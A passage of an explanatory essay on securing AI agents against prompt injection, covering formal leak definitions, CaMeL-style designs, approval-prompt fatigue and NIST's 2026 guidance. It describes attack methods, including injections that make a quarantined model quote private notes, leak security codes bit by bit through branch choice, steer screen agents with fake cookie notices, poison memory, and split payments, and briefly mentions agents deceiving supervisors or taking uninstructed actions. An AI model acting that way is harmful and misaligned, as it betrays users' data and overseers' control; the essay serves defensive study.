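The hard part is defining a leak. A rule that outsiders may never learn anything private would stop an assistant from sending its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, even if the user wants it to. The paper instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan and has the same checks on its tools, but its model never obeys untrusted text. An injection causes a leak only if the attacker learns something that no message to the reference agent would have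 revealed.

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. This isn't a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the instruction also extracts a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no meeting request would have produced the code.

In the paper's notation, a run *t* is one complete execution of an agent. Sec(*t*) lists the user's secrets in that run, Act(*t*) is what the attacker wrote, and Obs(*t*) is what the attacker saw. Two runs *t*₁ and *t*₂ leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if

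Sec(*t*₁) = σ₁, Sec(*t*₂) = σ₂, Act(*t*₁) = Act(*t*₂) and Obs(*t*₁) ≠ Obs(*t*₂).

The attacker wrote the same text both times but saw different results, and so can tell which secret the user has. The real agent O is relatively secure with respect to the reference agent V if, for all runs *t*₁ and *t*₂ of O,

leak(*t*₁, *t*₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ there are runs *v*₁ and *v*₂ of V with leak(*v*₁, *v*₂, σ₁, σ₂).

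Each reference run must start with the same stored data and trusted inputs as the run it matches. The calendar passes because the attacker's text may differ between the two runs.

The definition can accept an injection that reveals more at once than the reference agent would. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker only whether a guess at a PIN is right. For any two PINs, some guess would tell them apart, so the definition accepts an injection that reveals the whole PIN at once. The paper's stricter version rejects this. Neither version rules out an injection that deletes a file without revealing anything, and an agent that refuses every request satisfies both.

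### Private notes in a reply

One of the 25 agents follows the dual LLM pattern without labels. Its plan is to read the user's private notes and an email, give both to the quarantined model to write a reply, and send that reply. Without an attack, the reply would depend only on the email. An injection makes the quarantined model quote the notes, and the agent then sends them to the attacker. The attacker has added no action to the plan, because the user already wanted to send the attacker a reply.

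Software that uses labels like CaMeL's marks the reply as private, because the quarantined model had the notes when writing it, and refuses to send it. This stops the leak however the quarantined model behaves, but it also blocks every honest reply. If the attacker can see refused requests in full, for example in an error message, the notes leak anyway. A designer could keep the notes away from the quarantined model, but only where a good reply doesn't need them.

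Labels also don't stop information from leaking through which message the plan sends. In another of the agents, the plan queries the quarantined model and sends the attacker "1" or "0" depending on the answer. Both messages are constants that contain nothing private, so they pass the label check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and the attacker then learns a fact about the notes from the message.

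One such fact may not matter much, but if the plan runs again for every email, 20 emails could reveal 20 binary digits, enough to identify any six-digit security code. CaMeL has a strict mode, designed to close this leak, that also labels a value according to the conditions that led to it, but the researchers left it for future work. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a related gap in CaMeL, which adds no label when the program skips a branch, even though skipping it can also reveal information. FIDES deliberately does not track leaks of this kind.

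### Verdicts on other defences

The paper applies the same definition to simpler defences:

| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Withdraw every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, and never give it back | Secure for every plan |
| Withdraw the email tool at a later step in the plan | Leaks, because the injection can act first |
| Allow one email, which the plan sends before reading untrusted text | Secure against injected emails |
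| Allow one email, which the plan sends after reading untrusted text | Leaks, because the injection can use up the allowance |
| Have the user approve the next email, whatever it contains | Leaks |
| Have the user approve the exact email | Secure, unless the attacker can see when each step happens |
| Spotlighting | Leaks, unless the model always respects the markers |

The top row is the strongest result, although it assumes that each injection makes a single tool call. The drawback is that an assistant can't email Bob if it loses its email tool when it opens the meeting notes.

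A designer also has to treat every untrusted source as untrusted, including the agent's own memory. The researchers modelled SpAIware, an attack reported in 2024 in which a web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. Restoring the tools at the start of each new conversation is unsafe, even though the model has not read anything yet, because the software then loads the memory with the attacker's instruction in it. The proof of security holds again if the software also withdraws the tools when it loads the memory.

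All of these results assume that a trusted planner fixed the plan before the agent read anything untrusted. The paper excludes agents that choose each action as they go, because they have no plan for a reference agent to follow.

### Work that nobody can plan in advance

Many useful requests need this kind of agent. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user whose manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email about a staff event. The user asks the agent to do what the email asks and pay from the team account. The email may contain an invoice, a question about numbers and a request for a form, and nobody knows which tools the agent will need until it reads the email.

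A plan written in advance would block an injection in that email, but it couldn't complete the task. Letting the planner read the email and labelling everything it does afterwards as untrusted doesn't work well either. In an ordinary program, a branch eventually ends, and so does its influence. An agent that makes a new decision after every observation never reaches that point, so the restrictions build up until it can do almost nothing, a problem computer scientists call label creep.

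The design in *Trident* adds a third model to the dual LLM pattern, to write the security policy from trusted inputs alone. The planning model learns about the email only through answers from fixed lists, and ordinary software counts how many bits of information they carry. If the answers may carry β bits, and signals such as failed queries another σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β + σ)

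courses of action that an outsider could tell apart. With a total of 10 bits, that is 1,024.

Limiting the number of possible outcomes doesn't limit how bad one of them can be, so the policy has to limit the damage. In the caterer example, the policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 and takes the account number from the company's record of approved suppliers. An attacker who has altered the email can't redirect the money to a new account, but they can still inflate the bill because no trusted record contains the right amount.

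The researchers built 45 tasks to test this kind of work. With four models, the design completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack, more on average than CaMeL, FIDES or Progent. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the actions that needed approval. These results are encouraging, but they come from the designers' own benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026), a separate benchmark with 60 open-ended tasks, tested ten other defences and found almost all either insecure or too restrictive.

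Requests also differ in how much they specify. In the caterer example, the user specified the event and the account, so a policy can enforce those details. If the user says only "Do what Jane's email says", or asks the office assistant to do whatever Bob requested in the notes, no policy can always distinguish the user's intention from an attacker's.

### Agents that operate a screen

Planning ahead seems even harder for an agent that works through a computer's screen, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that a planner can still write the whole plan without seeing the screen, if it prepares for enough possibilities. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions, such as whether a login page is open. Ordinary software uses the answers to choose among branches the planner has already written.

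These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

The researchers report that the design kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded, but a user would not know in advance which attempt to choose. On a single attempt, the design completed 28% of the same tasks. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

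An attacker can't add a click to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes, which the researchers call branch steering. For instance, an advertisement might imitate a cookie notice, so that the quarantined model reports a notice and the agent clicks on the advertisement because the plan tells it to click on cookie notices. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to check the first. Some attacks got past both checks, and stricter checks blocked more legitimate work.

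CaMeL's policies are little help here. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but a click at a certain point on the screen might close a window or make a payment. The software would first have to determine what the click would do, and it would have to rely on the screen the attacker has altered.

### Whether people read approval prompts

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, most designs ask the user. In 2023 Willison expected people to click "OK" without reading, and there is now some evidence that they do.

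Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest study. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

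The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The company also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic check to replace the prompts. But smaller studies had similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

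Better-informed users might not do much better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. A user asked to approve sending a document to an address that looks like Bob's has no reason to refuse unless they know his real address.

The main reply is that agents with good policies need to ask for permission less often, as Kolluri and colleagues found with Prudentia. *Flowsh* reports a similar advantage under attack. Its users would have seen an average of 1.2 requests before refusing one that stopped the attack, compared with 3.5 for a standard sandbox, which restricts what an agent's commands can access. But the agent still needs approvals for some tasks. When the researchers refused every request, it completed 58.8% of the office-style tasks, down from 88.2%.

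Reducing the number of approval prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the right actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that needed 0.75 prompts per task on AgentDojo's legitimate tasks. An attacker could still split a large payment into small ones that the policy allowed without asking the user. This attack worked every time until the researchers added a limit on the total, after which it never worked. The study used simulated users, so it did not test whether real users would read the prompts.

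Users may pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, though perhaps often because they want the work done differently. CaMeL also produces a plan that a user could inspect before anything runs, but the plan would not include Bob's address because the assistant would not have read the notes yet.

### What companies use

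Google's Chrome browser is the best-documented large product to borrow from these designs. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate critic model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, an arrangement partly inspired by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. But the main planning model still reads web pages, and Parker calls it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection. The critic may catch a purchase the user never asked for, but it is less likely to catch a wrong detail in a requested purchase because it can't compare the detail with the page.

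Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the second list.

Microsoft offers FIDES to developers as an experimental feature, but says most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions. ConductorOne, which sells software for managing access permissions, says its product separates privileged agents from quarantined ones. Sequrity AI's *Single-LLM vs. Dual-LLM Agents* documents the company's own commercial version of CaMeL's approach.

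*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found a "serious and substantial gap" between the research and five commercial agents. The products relied mainly on asking the user for permission, and often the only alternative was a language model that reviewed each action. Claude Code has moved toward this kind of automatic review. Its check caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, far more than the testers did, but it is a trained classifier, so it gives no guarantee.

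How many organisations run a fully split design, how much legitimate work it blocks for them, and how often anyone attacks it remain undocumented.

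## 2026: NIST's proof, its consultation and its new draft

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's argument that engineers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they have fixed SQL injection. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected them. Safer habits came only after a decade of data theft. He thinks a similar wave of breaches may follow if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

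David C mainly advises limiting the consequences by using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. He recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the office assistant would lose access to the user's files and email as soon as it opened meeting notes that a stranger can edit. It could not delete or leak anything, but it also could not send Bob his document. A dual LLM design would let the assistant send it, though perhaps to the false address.

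He considers measures that make attacks harder, such as marking untrusted text, a useful addition, but he distrusts any product whose seller claims it can "stop" injection. He also advises companies to log what the model reads, writes and does, because an attacker will probably need several tries and a run of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

### A proof based on Gödel's theorem

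On June 9, 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, first author on the agency's guidance on attacks, wrote the proof. It appeared in May in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and an earlier version dates from December 2025.

The proof draws on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

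Vassilev supposes that an organisation has a policy under which its system blocks some prompts and accepts the rest. He first assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. The number of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. He also imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

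1. Choose a whole number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits." A short program can print a million copies of one letter, but a million random letters usually need a program about as long as the text itself.
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.
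3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one forbidden prompt. A search program could then go through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts.
4. The length of this search program is *c* + log₂ *n* bits, where *c* is a constant, because *n* is the only part of it that changes. If *n* is a million, log₂ *n* is only about 20. For a large enough *n*, the search program is therefore shorter than *n* bits.
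5. But then a program shorter than *n* bits outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement that the checker has just verified. So the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

### The gap between the theorem and its conclusion

The argument works up to this point and is essentially Chaitin's theorem applied to prompts. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which does not follow. The statement that the checker can't verify is about program length, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how long a program must be to output it. In fact, Vassilev takes *x* from the set of prompts that the policy blocks.

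A filter that rejects every prompt shows the gap. It has a single rule and no adversarial prompt can get past it, yet the theorem still applies to it. Such a filter would be useless, but to prove that every *useful* filter lets some adversarial prompt through, Vassilev would need an assumption about which legitimate prompts the system must accept, and the proof has none.

The conclusion may still be true of useful filters. Vassilev also argues informally, without relying on Gödel, that a finite set of rules can't anticipate every way to disguise a harmful request, because ordinary language is ambiguous. A question about how people break banks' encryption, for example, might come from a historian, a student or a thief. The tests of published defences and the competition in which attackers hijacked all 13 models are better evidence for NIST's claim than the theorem.

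Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This version has the same gap, but he adds a more persuasive practical point. No company can test a filter on every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten tokens, and many models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens at once.

### Whether it applies to permission checks

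Vassilev defines guardrails broadly, including filters and training but also approval workflows and policy engines, which are programs that check each action against written rules. In NIST's announcement, he says that for any defensive infrastructure around an AI system, there is potentially a prompt that can defeat it. If this were true of permission checks too, splitting permissions would offer no firmer protection than a good filter.

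Suppose the office assistant may send email only to addresses in the company's staff directory. Ordinary software compares the recipient with the directory just before each email goes out. An injection may change the address the assistant proposes, but it can't change the comparison. An engineer can confirm this by examining the software, without testing any prompts, much as a programmer can know that a parameterised query is safe for every input.

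Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proving that some agent designs are secure. It shows that some true statements can't be proved within a given set of rules, but many others can. The researchers who modelled 25 small agents with a proof assistant proved some of the designs secure against any text an attacker could write. Their definition of security was limited. The directory rule is also limited, because it would let the AI assistant send Bob the wrong document.

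The argument about ambiguous language is relevant again when a check has to work out what the user wanted. A list of addresses can't settle whether Bob really asked for the salary file. If a designer gives that question to another model, the check becomes a filter and has a filter's weaknesses. So Vassilev's case is reasonable for filters, trained models and permission checks that rely on a model's judgement. It does not apply to a check on a simple fact if that fact comes from a source the attacker can't change.

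### Monitoring and updating

NIST draws a policy from the proof. Organisations should stop treating security as something they finish before release, and should instead do three things for as long as the system runs:

- employ "red teams", people who look for new attacks before real attackers find them
- update the guardrails whenever somebody discovers a new attack
- plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

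This policy makes sense even without the theorem. Filters need updating because attacks and models keep changing. Permission checks also need updating, because each new tool or data source may open a route that the old rules don't cover.

The second item partly conflicts with the advice of David C, who warns against blocking known phrases because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. Vassilev thinks updating a policy to cover each newly discovered prompt may work, since an attack that beat the old policy may fail against the new one. Both may be right, because blocking one exact wording achieves little, but retraining a model on many new attacks can make it resist similar ones.

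Vassilev's goal is to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. That is harder when many organisations use the same model, because an attacker can spread the cost over many victims. An attack that costs $100,000 to develop loses money if it steals $1,000 from one company, but makes a profit if it steals the same amount from 500 others. Vassilev points out that a weakness found in one company's system is usually soon exploited in others that share it. The third item, limiting the damage, therefore matters a great deal, because it reduces what the attacker gains from each victim. Split permissions are one way to limit the damage.

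### CAISI's request for advice on agents

CAISI had meanwhile asked the public how to secure agents. It published its request in the Federal Register (2026) on January 8 and set a deadline of March 9. CAISI said the answers might inform its tests and technical guidelines. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Lam (2026) count over 80 substantive responses.

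Most of the respondents sell AI systems or security products, or represent companies that do. According to Wallsten and Lam, they generally regarded indirect prompt injection as the main threat and did not think a model's own resistance to it was enough. They most often asked NIST to extend its existing security standards to agents instead of writing a separate set.

### Perplexity's layers

The AI company Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of users, responded to NIST's consultation. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, is a lightly edited version of that response. They recommend several layers of defence because they expect attackers to get past any single one.

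| Layer | What it does | Main weakness, according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Detects, removes or marks hostile text before the model reads it | False alarms, cost and delay |
| Model | Trains the model to rank instructions by source | The ranking is a learned convention, so an attacker may overcome it |
| Execution | Runs the agent in an isolated environment and keeps untrusted text from choosing its tool calls, as CaMeL does | Someone has to define the legitimate sequences of actions in advance |
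| Deterministic limits | Uses ordinary code to block forbidden actions, whatever the model outputs | Detailed permissions are difficult to write and maintain |

The problem of false alarms is worse than a detector's accuracy suggests, because attacks are rare. Let *b* be the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged input is really an attack is

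*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose one email in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of a million emails, it will flag 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless emails, so only about 1% of its warnings will be correct. If the agent discards everything the detector flags, it will lose about 100 harmless emails for each attack it stops. An agent reads many web pages, emails and tool results during a task, so the mistakes and delays add up.

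At the model layer, Li and colleagues suggest that a model may obey the wrong text even after training because models tend to give more weight to recent tokens and developers train them to comply with the latest request. The designer's instructions usually come first, so later text has an advantage. Newer models generally follow the ranking better, but most tests of this use trivial conflicts, such as whether to write in capital letters. Good results are therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse to send a stranger a confidential file.

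The deterministic layer is the last line of defence. It includes lists of permitted tools, checks on the format of tool inputs, and limits on how often an agent can take sensitive actions such as payments or deletions. In the office assistant, a limit of one email per request would stop a hijacked model from mailing out the user's files one after another, but it would still allow the single email to Bob's false address.

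Li and colleagues call this the most mature layer because companies already use it widely. But they count human confirmation as part of it, which is questionable. Ordinary code can guarantee that the user sees a confirmation request, but not that they read it. To address user fatigue, Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval only when an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold the user has chosen, and giving users regular summaries of what the agent has done. The protection would then depend on the risk estimate, which an attacker may be able to influence if a model produces it.

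They also propose combining permissions based on an agent's role, a method NIST researchers originally developed for human staff, with a cap on the total risk an agent may take. This would require far fewer rules than setting a separate permission for every combination of tool and data.

Perplexity has a commercial interest in criticizing CaMeL. It sells general-purpose agents, which have to accept requests that nobody can plan in advance, so a standard that required a fixed plan would make its products much less useful. The criticism is still fair, because CaMeL failed to complete many legitimate tasks in tests.

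### Other responses

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI and generally favours stricter controls. In the institute's *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) accepts that one AI system can usefully supervise another but argues that this must never be the primary control. Mallah says software outside the model should come first, since it "cannot be deceived because it does not reason." This argument would count against products such as Claude Code that have replaced approval prompts with a trained classifier.

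Mallah mainly worries about a capable agent deliberately deceiving its supervisor. For prompt injection, a simpler reason to agree with him is that a supervising model may read the same hostile text as the agent, as Willison pointed out in 2022.

Mallah also wants permissions to expire unless someone renews them, and a person to authorise any action the agent can't undo. Expiry would help the office assistant's user, who may have connected an email account for one job and forgotten about it. Mallah points out that many agents hold broad credentials indefinitely, so an attacker who hijacks one may gain access to every account it can use.

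The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* puts more weight on usefulness. The forum represents leading AI developers, which have an interest in selling capable agents. Like Perplexity, it supports deterministic controls, but it argues that these alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, so developers may add classifiers that flag suspicious inputs and outputs. In its separate response to CAISI, the forum argued for at least one deterministic layer, according to Wallsten and Lam.

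It also identifies a problem with expiring permissions. An agent that updates the user's calendar from their inbox every morning needs the same access each day. If the permission expires after each use, the user has to approve it every morning and will probably stop paying attention. If it doesn't expire, an attacker can try again the next day. Mallah and the forum therefore disagree more about how much convenience users should give up for these controls than about which controls to use.

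The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) suggests treating patterns of indirect injection as threat information that companies can share. The existing federal policy statement on sharing such information, from 2014, mainly covers technical signs such as malicious web addresses. Sharing information about attacks would support NIST's policy of continuous updates, particularly since an attack on one model often works on others. Many trade associations asked NIST to keep its guidance voluntary and avoid detailed requirements.

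Wallsten and Lam doubt that voluntary guidance stays voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, government buyers to write it into contracts, and insurers to ask about it. If they are right, NIST's choice between "may" and "should" could affect companies that have no legal duty to follow the guidance. The guidance could also affect competition. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance designed around the largest companies' resources could shut out small ones. Several companies that sell identity systems want agents to have verifiable identities, and some are promoting their own designs as the basis for a standard.

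### Control overlays

Amazon and Microsoft were among the respondents who wanted NIST to add material on agents to existing standards such as SP 800-53, a long catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for a particular kind of system. The topics of NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project include agents, language models, and systems for prediction and classification, according to workshop slides from January 2026 (NIST, 2026).

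An overlay could be much more useful to designers than the 2025 edition, which advises that they may assume injection is possible but leaves the details to them. SP 800-53 already has controls for matters such as least privilege and the flow of information between systems. An overlay could specify how these controls apply when a model reads untrusted text, and an auditor could then check whether an organisation had followed it.

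### The November draft

On November 9, 2026, NIST published a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev and colleagues. In a bulletin to subscribers that day, NIST described the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft has an index of attacks, and NIST has added a separate one for attacks on agents, both meant to help readers find an attack and refer to it precisely. The 2025 edition noted that researchers' results are often hard to compare, and the indexes could help with this if people who test defences use the same labels.

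The bulletin gives no details of the draft's advice on prompt injection, so it does not show whether NIST has kept the 2025 wording on assuming that injection is possible, or the examples of several models with different permissions and well-defined interfaces. NIST expects the draft's terms to inform other standards and future practice guides.

The draft's switch from "AI" to "SI" could mislead a company that runs an ordinary office assistant into thinking the draft is about more powerful systems. Superintelligence normally means AI far more capable than people, but NIST still lists "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot" among the draft's keywords.

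The same change appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA and published in October 2026. It names a NIST Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently CAISI under a new name. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. Actions that an attacker directed don't count as uninstructed, so a hijacked agent's actions would not be control incidents, although much of the advice on monitoring and shutting down agents would still be useful.

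NIST is accepting comments on the draft until December 18, 2026.
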